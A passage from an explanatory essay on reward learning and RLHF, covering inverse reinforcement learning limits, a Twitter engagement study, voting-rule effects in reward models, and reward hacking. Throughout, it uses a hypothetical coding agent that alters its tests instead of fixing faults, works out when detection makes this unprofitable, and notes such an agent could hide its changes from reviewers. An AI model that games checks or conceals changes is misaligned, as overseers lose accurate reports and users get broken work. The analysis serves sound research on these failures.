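γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over the first two steps the added amounts are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

The terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. Each later step cancels the term left by the step before it, and the discount shrinks the last term towards zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. All policies therefore gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

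Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 5 whenever the coding agent has a certain file open and 0 otherwise. Opening the file adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward. Closing it on the next step subtracts 5, which the discount reduces to 4.5, so the two cancel out. The agent therefore behaves exactly as it would have without the extra term, even though someone who read this reward function might think it strongly prefers to open files.

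*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that, in a single environment with noisily optimal behaviour, an observer can identify the reward only up to shaping, however much data they have. This is less serious than the zero reward, because reward functions that differ only by shaping recommend the same policies as long as the discount and the environment stay the same. Observers can also watch people in several environments, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently different environments guarantee a reward that transfers to new ones. For instance, unlocking the files would help show whether the coding agent cares about repairs or only about passing checks.

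### One behaviour, opposite rewards

More environments don't help if we drop the assumption that people act nearly optimally. People procrastinate, overlook options and pay too much for things, in regular patterns that don't look like random slips. An observer then has to infer both the reward function and the rule that turns it into a policy, which *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls the planner. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and bad habits. If R is the reward, p the planner and π the policy, the observer sees only π and has to find p and R such that p(R) = π. This is like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to say what they are.

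Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer that knows the environment completely and knows what the person would do in every state, so further observation could teach it nothing. They prove that even then, every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour, given a suitable planner.

The same reasoning applies to machines, and researchers have begun to read language models' preferences from their choices. Take a coding agent that alters its checks whenever it can. At least three explanations fit:

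| Explanation | Reward for altering the checks | Reward for anything else | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Minimiser | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Alters the checks whatever the reward |

We can extend the table to every other situation by giving the maximiser a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does there, and the minimiser −1. All three explanations then predict the same behaviour everywhere, but they disagree about the agent's most-preferred outcome. For the maximiser it is altered checks, for the minimiser altered checks are the worst possible outcome, and the creature of habit has no preference.

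The agent is very unlikely to be a perfect minimiser, but people's choices often raise milder versions of the puzzle. A man who goes to the betting shop every Friday may love betting, be an addict who dreads Fridays, or just go out of habit. His visits fit all three explanations, so an AI system that wants to help him can't tell from them whether to drive him there, hide his wallet or leave him alone. The system also can't find a policy that is safe whichever explanation is true. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, the gap between the best total reward available and the total that a policy earns. Whatever the system does, there is some reward function by which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

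Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour, as a scientist normally would, leads to explanations like the three in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair of planner and reward that explains the behaviour contains enough information to write the behaviour down, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The programs for these three explanations are hardly longer than that. The creature of habit, for example, needs only the agent's behaviour and an instruction to ignore the reward.

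The explanation we want of a person's behaviour is probably much longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to include both facts. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument only as a conjecture, supported by evidence that views of what is rational vary between cultures and that people judge their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. Their argument about opposites is more secure. If a planner and reward explain someone's behaviour, so do the reversed planner and the reversed reward, and the reversed pair is longer by little more than two minus signs. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether someone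 is pursuing a thing or failing to avoid it.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", with the person's behaviour as the "is" and her reward function as the "ought". The comparison is a little misleading, because what someone wants is also a fact about her, even when her behaviour doesn't show what it is. What she wants becomes an "ought" for an AI system only if we have already decided that the system ought to pursue it.

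### Building in assumptions about people

People manage this inference every day. Friends of the man who bets on Fridays would probably agree about whether he enjoys it, and might well be right. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour alone, such as which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope a few will be enough, with data supplying the rest.

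Some methods for inferring preferences from choices also model human error. Owain Evans and colleagues, for example, designed methods that infer a person's preferences together with particular biases, including short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, which makes people impatient about rewards that are close at hand. If a man decides every Monday to stay at home but gives in and bets every Friday, such a method might infer that he is impatient and not that he loves betting. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions two ways of improving these models: adding detail by hand, or learning the model of behaviour from data. People are also often still finding out what they like. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), several methods that model human error assume that a person's policy stays fixed, which poorly describes someone in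 the first month of a new hobby.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites an empirical study in which wrong models of behaviour produced large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the models improved. But no model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small mistake in the model can distort the inferred reward.

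Skalse and Abate found that small errors in an observer's assumptions can cause large errors in the reward function inferred from an agent's choices. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. They proved that if the observer assumes even a very slightly wrong discount factor, no method based on the usual models can guarantee an error below 0.5, a distance at which two reward functions are almost unrelated. The same is true if the observer is very slightly wrong about how actions lead from one state to another.

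An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.90 treats two reward functions as interchangeable if they differ by a shaping term, 0.90Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If the person's real discount factor is 0.91, the harmless term would have been 0.91Φ(s′) − Φ(s), so the observer's term is off by −0.01Φ(s′). Φ can be any size. If it is 1,000 for the betting shop and 0 elsewhere, the observer may end up with a reward function that includes a spurious penalty of 10 for going there, which would outweigh the man's other concerns if they are worth about 1 each. Published estimates of how people discount the future differ by far more than 0.01.

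This result is about what can be guaranteed, so a typical inference may not go so badly wrong. An observer could rule out reward functions with very large shaping terms, but Skalse and Abate point out that it would then have to make sure it hadn't ruled out the true one. Some mistakes are also harmless. An observer that is wrong only about β, the reliability with which someone picks the better action, still ranks the policies correctly. Skalse and Abate still recommend caution in using the method to find out what people want, and suggest combining it with other sources of information.

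In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) present a method that learns from demonstrations and from comparisons between pairs of trajectories, much as developers of language models train reward models on people's comparisons of outputs. The method learns what each value amounts to in practice and how much weight a particular agent gives it. They tested it in two simulations, one about firefighting and one about choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. But people supply the list of values before learning starts, and the method assumes that an agent combines them as a weighted sum. These are reasonable assumptions about what people care about, but they don't come from the demonstrations.

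An observer can also ask people what they want. The robot would have learned about the apple by asking. But an observer who relies on the answers has to assume that people know what they want and report it honestly. When someone says one thing and does another, the observer also has to decide which to believe.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Social media companies face this decision on a large scale. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes. Ranking by engagement treats engagement as a revealed preference. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked whether users wanted what the algorithm chose for them.

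The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each user, hiding them while collecting them. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including what emotions its author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

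The algorithm's selection contained more anger than the most recent tweets (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). It also left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17). Users wanted to see the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the recent ones (0.06), and they wanted its political tweets less (−0.18). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform when the algorithm chooses. Someone who looked only at time spent would conclude that users preferred the algorithm's selection.

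These are small to moderate effects, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study covered only one moment, so it can't show what such a feed does to people over a year. But it is good evidence that engagement is a poor measure of what users want from political content, since people can pay attention to things they don't want more of.

Milli and colleagues then ranked the same tweets, about twenty for each user, by what the user had said they wanted to see. The ten highest were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's selection. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets hostile to the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Milli and colleagues caution that with only about twenty tweets to choose from, there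 may have been few civil ones from political opponents. Still, some users seem to have meant it when they said they wanted to read attacks on their opponents.

The researchers also tried breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of those that weren't hostile to the other side. This greatly reduced such hostility without showing users more tweets from their own side. The resulting feed may well be better, but the reason for ranking tweets this way comes from a view about what is good for political life, not from what users said they wanted.

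### When the preference is known

Even if Twitter could infer exactly what each user wanted, it would still have to decide whether to show attacks on the other side to users who wanted them. Gabriel doubts that revealed preferences have any authority over what an AI system ought to do. He thinks satisfying them is at best a very weak proxy for something that does matter, such as happiness or autonomy.

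He gives three reasons, which mostly hold even if the system knows people's preferences perfectly. People want things that harm them, because of addiction, extreme impatience or sometimes a desire to hurt themselves. They also want things for other people, such as control over a neighbour's private life or a rival's humiliation, and a system that automatically counted those wishes would harm the neighbour and the rival. And, like Elster's fox, people adapt their preferences to what they can get, so a tutoring system that gave children as much help as they asked for might repeat the discrimination that had taught some of them to expect no help.

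A defender of relying on observed choices could argue that people are entitled to run their own lives, so a system should respect even their bad choices. This argument is strong if a gambler is betting money he can spare, but weaker if he needs the money for rent. It also depends on a moral principle about autonomy, which a record of choices cannot establish. Some gamblers ask casinos to turn them away in future, and a system that learns from one of them has to decide whether to act on that request or on his next attempt to get in.

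Gabriel adds that the designers must decide whose behaviour the system should learn from. Leaving out sociopaths requires a standard for judging behaviour, just as leaving Hitler's values out of "human values" did. He concludes that AI can't become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, because people could be mistaken.

More evidence about someone's preferences can resolve doubt about what she wants, but it doesn't settle what ought to happen. A host who isn't sure whether his guest wants the last apple can get more evidence by asking her. If she admits that she does, he still has to decide whether to give it to her or to a child who has had no dinner.

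## Can a learned reward specify the right objective?

Developers of language models ask people, many thousands of times, which of two answers to the same request is better. A reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers that nobody has compared, and the developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores. They call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the scores were right, a language model that most preferred the highest-scoring answer would be pursuing the answer it ought to give.

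### What the score means

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ turns a difference between scores into a probability. This is Boltzmann rationality again, applied to two options. As with the two routes to work, equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

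As with utilities, only the differences between scores have meaning. If response A scores 1 point higher than response B, the reward model predicts that A will win 73% of their comparisons. The model gives the same scores whether every rater slightly prefers A and sometimes picks B by mistake, or 73% of raters are sure that A is better and 27% are equally sure that B is.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists disagreement between raters and circular preferences as ways the formula's assumptions fail. It also cites a proof that comparing answers two at a time can't reveal which mixture of preferences produced the comparisons. Raters would have to rank at least three answers at a time to reveal it.

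### When the majority's favourite loses

Suppose that 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Most raters like A best, and A beats each of the other answers by 60 to 40. One might expect the reward model to put A first, but Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted reward follows the Borda count, an old voting rule that adds up how often each option beats the others:

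- A: 0.6 against B and 0.6 against C, a total of 1.2.
- B: 0.4 against A and 1.0 against C, a total of 1.4.
- C: 0.4 against A and 0 against B, a total of 0.4.

So B comes first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with the same pattern of votes, using five people and three colours. Three of the five like blue best, but the reward favours red.

This is because the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted total number of wins equal its actual total. In our example, those scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C.

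| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | The model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

A's column totals are correct (60 + 60 and 42 + 78 both equal 120), but the model reverses the result of the contest between A and B.

If we remove C, A beats B by 60 to 40 and gets the higher score. Every rater considers C slightly worse than B, so C could be a clumsy rewording of B, yet including it lifts B above A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this a clone effect. Raters who understood the rule could also exploit it. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, A would win with a count of 1.2, against 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B.

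The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real developers have few comparisons for each prompt and need a model that generalises, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that this makes it harder to tell which voting rule is at work. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), RLHF respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each pair, and reweighting the comparisons can also restore this property when rewards are linear. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents a proof that when the reward must be a weighted sum of an answer's features, the fitted model can rank an answer below one that every rater likes less. These problems don't arise if the Bradley–Terry formula is true of the raters, in which case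 the answer with the highest reward also beats every other answer by a majority, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves.

B could be the right winner, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% of raters rank A last. B may well be the better answer if A is a joke that delights most people and insults the rest, but probably not if A is an accurate diagnosis and B is a soothing one. The comparisons are the same in both cases, so whoever chose the fitting method has decided how to treat disagreement, perhaps without noticing.

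Comparisons also don't record how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. Suppose the information inconveniences 80% of students by 1 unit and benefits the other 20% by 10. Including it would produce an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per student, but the reward model will learn to favour answers that leave it out, because most students prefer them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. A method can recover it when the differences between raters act like the same random noise on every answer.

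They also found the problem in real data. In one public dataset, some raters had picked the more helpful of two answers and others the less harmful. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on the whole, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time. The model trained on harmlessness did so only 4% of the time, but it was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. The combined model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, a compromise between the two aims, although no rater had been asked to balance them. When the researchers had a model estimate a range of scores for each answer and used the bottom of the range, the figure fell to 13%, with little loss in judging helpfulness. That method gives objections more weight than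 enthusiasm, which the comparisons don't require.

### When a proxy is safe to maximise

A reward model is a proxy for a true reward that the developers can't write down. Even a flawed proxy might be useful if increasing the proxy reward never reduced the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls the two reward functions unhackable when this holds. For a given environment and set of policies, two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable if they don't.

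Their main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and Markov rewards. If a set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on that set are equivalent on it, meaning that they rank its policies in the same order. A reward function is non-trivial if it doesn't give every policy in the set the same value. Roughly, a set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy that results from slightly changing its action probabilities. This is true of the set of all policies that depend only on the current state. It is also true of the set of policies that score within any fixed distance of the best, so the theorem still applies if we consider only well-trained agents.

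Skalse and colleagues illustrate the problem with a household robot. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the proxy reward counts only the attic and bedroom. If the robot must either always or never clean each room, the proxy and true rewards are an unhackable pair, because leaving out one room isn't a large enough error to reverse the ranking of any two policies. They become hackable if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom nine times out of ten earns a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. The proxy therefore ranks the attic policy higher, even though its true reward is lower.

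The result is more encouraging for a finite list of policies. If at least two of them lead to different behaviour, every reward function has a non-trivial proxy that isn't equivalent to it and can't be hacked. A designer would still have to find that proxy, and might need to know the true reward to do so.

The definition is very strict, since it counts a pair as hackable even if training would never discover any of the misranked policies. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, but they conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and checking the policy before relying on it.

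The identity claim requires less than unhackability because it concerns only the top of the ranking. Suppose the proxy gives 3 for cleaning the attic and 1 each for the bedroom and kitchen. This proxy misranks some policies, but it and the owner both rank cleaning the whole house first. If the attic takes as long as the other two rooms together, and the robot has time for only one of these jobs, it will clean the attic for a proxy reward of 3 rather than 2, although the owner would get more from a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that is right about the best outcome can therefore be wrong about the best attainable one, so a designer who doesn't know what will be attainable needs the rest of the ranking to be right as well.

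### How far the score and the quality diverge

In practice, developers limit how hard they optimise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual training loop, in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour, with distance measured by KL divergence. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained proxies on its judgements. As the language model moved away from its starting point, the gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the distance, then fell, while the proxy's score could keep rising. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this pattern has persisted across training methods. Retraining the reward model on fresh human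 feedback slows the pattern, with diminishing returns.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much better things get with more comparisons. In their simplified model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the average gain over the original model can't exceed

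s√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from M is easy to understand. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of n random draws from a bell curve is only about s√(2 log n) above the average. Returns therefore diminish very quickly. If the gain grows as √(log M), doubling it means raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, from a thousand to a trillion. The result also implies that K should grow only as fast as log(pM), because beyond that point the developer is mostly optimising the proxy's errors.

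They tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and with much smaller proxies. The formula accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its flatness. Because the gold standard was also a model, the experiment measured how well small models can learn a large model's labels and couldn't test whether those labels are right.

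Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a language model on medical and scientific questions. A second model, the verifier, determined its reward by checking each answer against a list of criteria, such as whether it mentioned a particular side effect. At regular intervals, three stronger models judged the same answers by the same criteria. The researchers measured how often all three rejected the credit that the trained model had newly started to get. With a weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. Most of the wrong credits were of recognisable types, such as credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion.

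The stronger verifier helped a good deal. The researchers then compared the medical model trained with it to the original model. Judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but when the same kinds of judges ignored the checklist and considered the answer as a whole, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by about 1 point, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by nearly 3. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it might mislead, and about 90% of the checklist's weight rewarded answers for including something, while less than 9% concerned errors or things to leave out.

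Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once and used only models as judges, although the judges agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as experts agree with one another. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes a similar comparison between a training judge and a stronger one, and also interprets the growing gap as hacking. Neither study relied mainly on human judges. Still, the checklist result is hard to attribute to verifier error, because the verifier mostly applied the standard it was given, and that standard omitted much of what makes medical advice good.

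### Rewarding the ladder instead of the key

Marklund and colleagues explain how a learned reward can mistake a means for an end, using the example of a person who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant that learns from this choice might conclude that she enjoys vegetables and cook more of them. But if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, a healthier ice cream would serve her better.

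Their formal case has three states. The agent starts in a common state worth 0, where it usually has to wait a long time before it can leave. It then moves to an intermediate state worth −1, from which it can reach the goal, worth a large amount M, before returning to the common state. The best policy is to keep repeating this cycle. If M is 20 and the average wait is 100 steps, each cycle takes about 102 steps and earns 19, or roughly 0.19 per step.

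Suppose the proxy is right about everything except the intermediate state, which it scores at 1 instead of −1 because good outcomes tend to follow it. Going round earns a proxy reward of 21 per round, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state forever earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest that any policy in this environment can get. The general theorem is that if the proxy mixes in at least some fixed share of the states' long-term value, however small, the same failure occurs whenever M is large enough and the wait is long enough.

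Sensible judgments by raters can still produce the wrong learned reward. People who compare short clips of behaviour tend to favour the clip that ends in a more promising position, but the usual fitting method treats their choices as judgments only of what happened in the clip. Marklund and colleagues proved that with unlimited comparisons of single steps, linked so that they connect all the states, the learned reward equals the long-term value of each state plus a constant. States that are useful only as means are then rewarded as if they were ends.

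Something similar happened in an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. The authors also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. It learns that resisting the urge for a minute is good, so it keeps producing one-minute successes and never cures anyone, since a cured patient would stop coming. Their theorem applies only to the three-state case, and they don't claim that real rewards are exact mixtures of reward and value. They expect trouble where the agent can't reach the real goal often and can stay in a promising but worthless position indefinitely.

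### A fine for altering the checks

The coding agent's reward also treats a means as an end, and an obvious remedy is a penalty. Altering the checks earns 9 and repairing the fault earns 7, so let reviewers deduct 5 whenever they detect an alteration, and let q be the probability that they detect it. The agent prefers the repair when

9 − 5q < 7, that is, when q > 0.4.

If reviewers catch 60% of alterations to the checks in the main program, altering them is worth 6 and the agent makes the repair instead. In a neglected area where reviewers catch only 10%, altering the checks is worth 8.5, so the agent alters them. The agent's most-preferred outcome matches the one its role requires only where reviewers catch enough alterations to make altering the checks worth less than the repair.

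Hacks are easier to detect when the detector can read the agent's reasoning. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) reports that model judges caught 62% of hacks with access to the reasoning and 44% without it, at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. A larger fine would compensate for a low probability of detection, q, but it would also penalize honest repairs that the detector had wrongly flagged. An agent that responds only to the fine also has as much reason to hide its changes, which lowers q, as to stop making them.

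### Can any amount of data produce a norm?

The difficulties so far have been about getting a reward function to match a true one. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that the project has a deeper problem. A rater who chooses one answer may be expressing a moral conviction or a whim, conforming, misunderstanding the options, or trying to influence the AI. The record is the same in every case. Following Hume, Spizzirri concludes that no amount of such data settles which answer people ought to choose.

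This argument conflates two kinds of ignorance. Developers may not know whether the rater misunderstood the options, but they could find out by asking her or by showing her the answers again with an explanation. They may also not know whether a sincere conviction of hers is right, and here Spizzirri has a point, because more records of what the rater and others choose would not tell them.

Spizzirri adds that human values have no common measure, so no single scale can represent them, and that AI systems change the world in ways that alter what our words for values mean. For example, developers might train a system to be "transparent" when the word means giving clear explanations. Once the system can give clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer, "transparent" could mean either that its explanations are clear or that they are accurate, and the old data doesn't indicate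 which to pursue.

His conclusion is narrower than the argument from Hume suggests. He objects to fixed specifications, meaning ones that are no longer revised in response to their effects, but accepts them for limited, well-supervised tools. He would like systems whose values keep developing through interaction. That is a reasonable response to words whose meanings change. But such a system needs a standard for deciding which revisions are improvements, as do the procedures for idealising preferences.

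### Reward as evidence

Wentworth and Lorell are more hopeful in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*. They use "reward" to mean the pleasure or disgust a person feels, not a number written by a designer. People often discover that they were wrong about what they value, and felt rewards, they suggest, are the evidence people learn from.

Their example is escamoles, a Mexican dish. You try some, enjoy them, and conclude that they are good. Then you learn that they are ant larvae, feel disgusted, and lower your opinion. When you hear that they are very healthy, you raise it again without feeling anything, because you already value health. Later you reflect that people have an automatic aversion to putting insects in their mouths. This aversion would have produced the disgust whatever your values were, so the disgust is weak evidence about them, and you partly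 reverse the drop it caused in your opinion. Statisticians call this "explaining away". Similarly, wet grass is weaker evidence of rain if you know that the sprinkler was on.

This is a plausible account of how people find out what they care about, and it explains why one shouldn't treat every pleasure or click as a value. But the argument establishes less than the title claims. Wentworth and Lorell locate a person's values in her mind, so they are inferring one fact about her, what she values, from another, what she feels. This leads to an "ought" only if she ought to pursue what she values. By the same method, Caligula could enjoy his first execution, rule out wine as the cause of his pleasure, and correctly conclude that he values cruelty.

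### An agent that doubts its objective

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the idea of reward as evidence a mathematical form, in two ways. In an assistance game, which they introduced in 2016, a person and a machine both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to learn it from what she does. In inverse reward design, from 2017, the machine treats the reward function its designer wrote as a clue to what the designer wanted, which may differ from what the function literally says. Both use Bayes' rule:

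P(r | d) ∝ P(d | r) × P(r).

P(r) is the probability the machine assigned to r being the true reward before it received the evidence d, which may be a choice, a comparison or a written reward function. The likelihood, P(d | r), is how probable that evidence would be if r were the true reward.

The agent's conclusion about its designer's aim depends mostly on the likelihood, which is the probability that a designer with a given aim would write this reward function. Suppose the coding agent thinks it equally probable that its designer wants working programs and that the designer only wants the checks to pass. The written function rewards passing checks and doesn't mention altering them. Inverse reward design assumes that designers write functions that work well in the environments they have in mind. If those environments all had locked files, designers with either aim would be equally likely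 to write this function, so the agent stays at 50%. But an agent that assumed designers foresee everything would reason that anyone who wanted working programs would have prohibited altering the checks. If it put the likelihood at 0.1 for a designer who wants working programs and 0.9 for one who only wants the checks to pass, it would become 90% sure that only the checks matter.

Suppose the repair is worth 7 either way, while altering the checks is worth 9 if only the checks matter and −10 if the program has to work. Two agents begin with the same beliefs and see the same evidence, but one concludes there is a 50% chance that only the checks matter, and the other concludes there is a 90% chance. For the first agent, altering the checks is worth −0.5 on average, so it makes the repair. For the second, altering the checks is worth 7.1 on average, so it alters them.

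A designer can justify choosing one likelihood over the other partly with evidence from psychology. Researchers could ask people with known aims to write reward functions and see how often they overlook something. But to know those aims, the researchers would have to trust what people say or do, which requires assumptions like the ones Armstrong and Mindermann found can't be inferred from behaviour. The list of possible rewards also matters, because if the agent starts by giving the true reward a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it.

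Spizzirri objects that assistance games only move Hume's gap, because assuming that people have a utility function is already a normative commitment. It would be more accurate to call this assumption a factual claim about a person's values, which may be false. The normative claim is that the machine ought to maximise her utility function, and an assistance game includes it in the rules by giving both players the same reward.

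Even so, doubt about the objective makes an agent behave better in some ways. Suppose the coding agent can ask the user which aim is right and then act on the answer, but asking lowers its payoff by 0.5. If the agent is 50% sure that only the checks matter, asking has an expected value of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 = 7.5, which is better than making the repair without asking. If it is 90% sure, asking has an expected value of 8.3, which is better than altering the checks, so asking can help even the agent with the poor likelihood. For similar reasons, an uncertain agent has grounds to accept correction and avoid steps it can't undo. But the benefit depends on the agent's doubt. An agent that is 99.9% sure that only the checks matter expects about 8.98 from altering them and 8.5 from asking first, so it doesn't ask.

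The user might answer that the agent should alter the checks, because a customer is coming to inspect the results tomorrow and the program has to look finished. The agent then has no doubt about what its user wants. But in a game where the user and the agent are the only players, the customer's interests count only if the user cares about them.

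## Does the gap persist in trained agents?

Even if developers write a reward function that counts the customer as well as the user, an agent trained on it may come to prefer something other than what the function scores highly. Researchers first showed this with agents that play simple video games. With language models, they can also offer choices, see what a model picks, and compare what it does with what it says it would do.

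### How reward changes a policy

Imagine a coding agent whose policy contains a single adjustable number, h. The agent repairs the fault with probability σ(h), where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula, and otherwise does nothing. When h is 0, it makes the repair half the time. Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, and the simplest of these changes h after each attempt by

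α × R × (the slope of log P as h changes),

where R is the reward, P is the probability the agent gave to the action it took, and α sets the size of the step. Suppose the agent makes the repair, R is 7 and α is 0.1. The slope is 1 − σ(0) = 0.5, so h rises by 0.35, and the probability of a repair next time rises from 50% to 59%. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, but the principle is the same.

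The reward of 7 determines how far h moves and has no effect after that. The agent never has to see the reward. If the developers stop giving rewards, the agent will still make the repair 59% of the time.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that agents trained by reinforcement learning won't, in general, come to care mainly about reward, because reward strengthens whatever thinking led up to it. For example, someone who goes out for pizza may be thinking that her friends are fun and that the shop is nearby. The pleasure of eating strengthens those thoughts, so she becomes keener on friends and pizza. She would become keener on reward itself only if she had gone to the shop thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be.

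The same goes for a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. A clever robot might work out what the button does. But if training has made it care about tidying up, it can foresee that pressing the button would teach it to press buttons instead of tidying, so it has a reason to leave the button alone.

Turner answers the objection that training selects agents for getting high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in every training level, selecting agents that reach the goal also selects agents that reach red objects. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but many people use contraception to avoid having children.

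Another objection is based on theorems that reinforcement learning eventually finds the highest-reward policy. Some of these theorems apply to algorithms that consider every possible action. If cocaine on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, such an algorithm would send the agent to get it. Turner points out that real agents don't explore like this, and that an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

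Turner's argument shows that an agent trained on reward isn't a reward-seeker by definition, but it does less to show that reward-seeking is unlikely. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over pizza that gave them no pleasure. He also says he hasn't analysed what happens when training starts from a language model already trained on a great deal of text. Such a model may have read about rewards and graders before it receives its first reward, so training may strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already has.

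Turner advises developers to stop looking for an objective that is safe to maximise and instead work on growing good thinking inside the agent. This may well be better engineering, but developers would still need to know which kinds of thinking are good.

### The agent that ran past the coin

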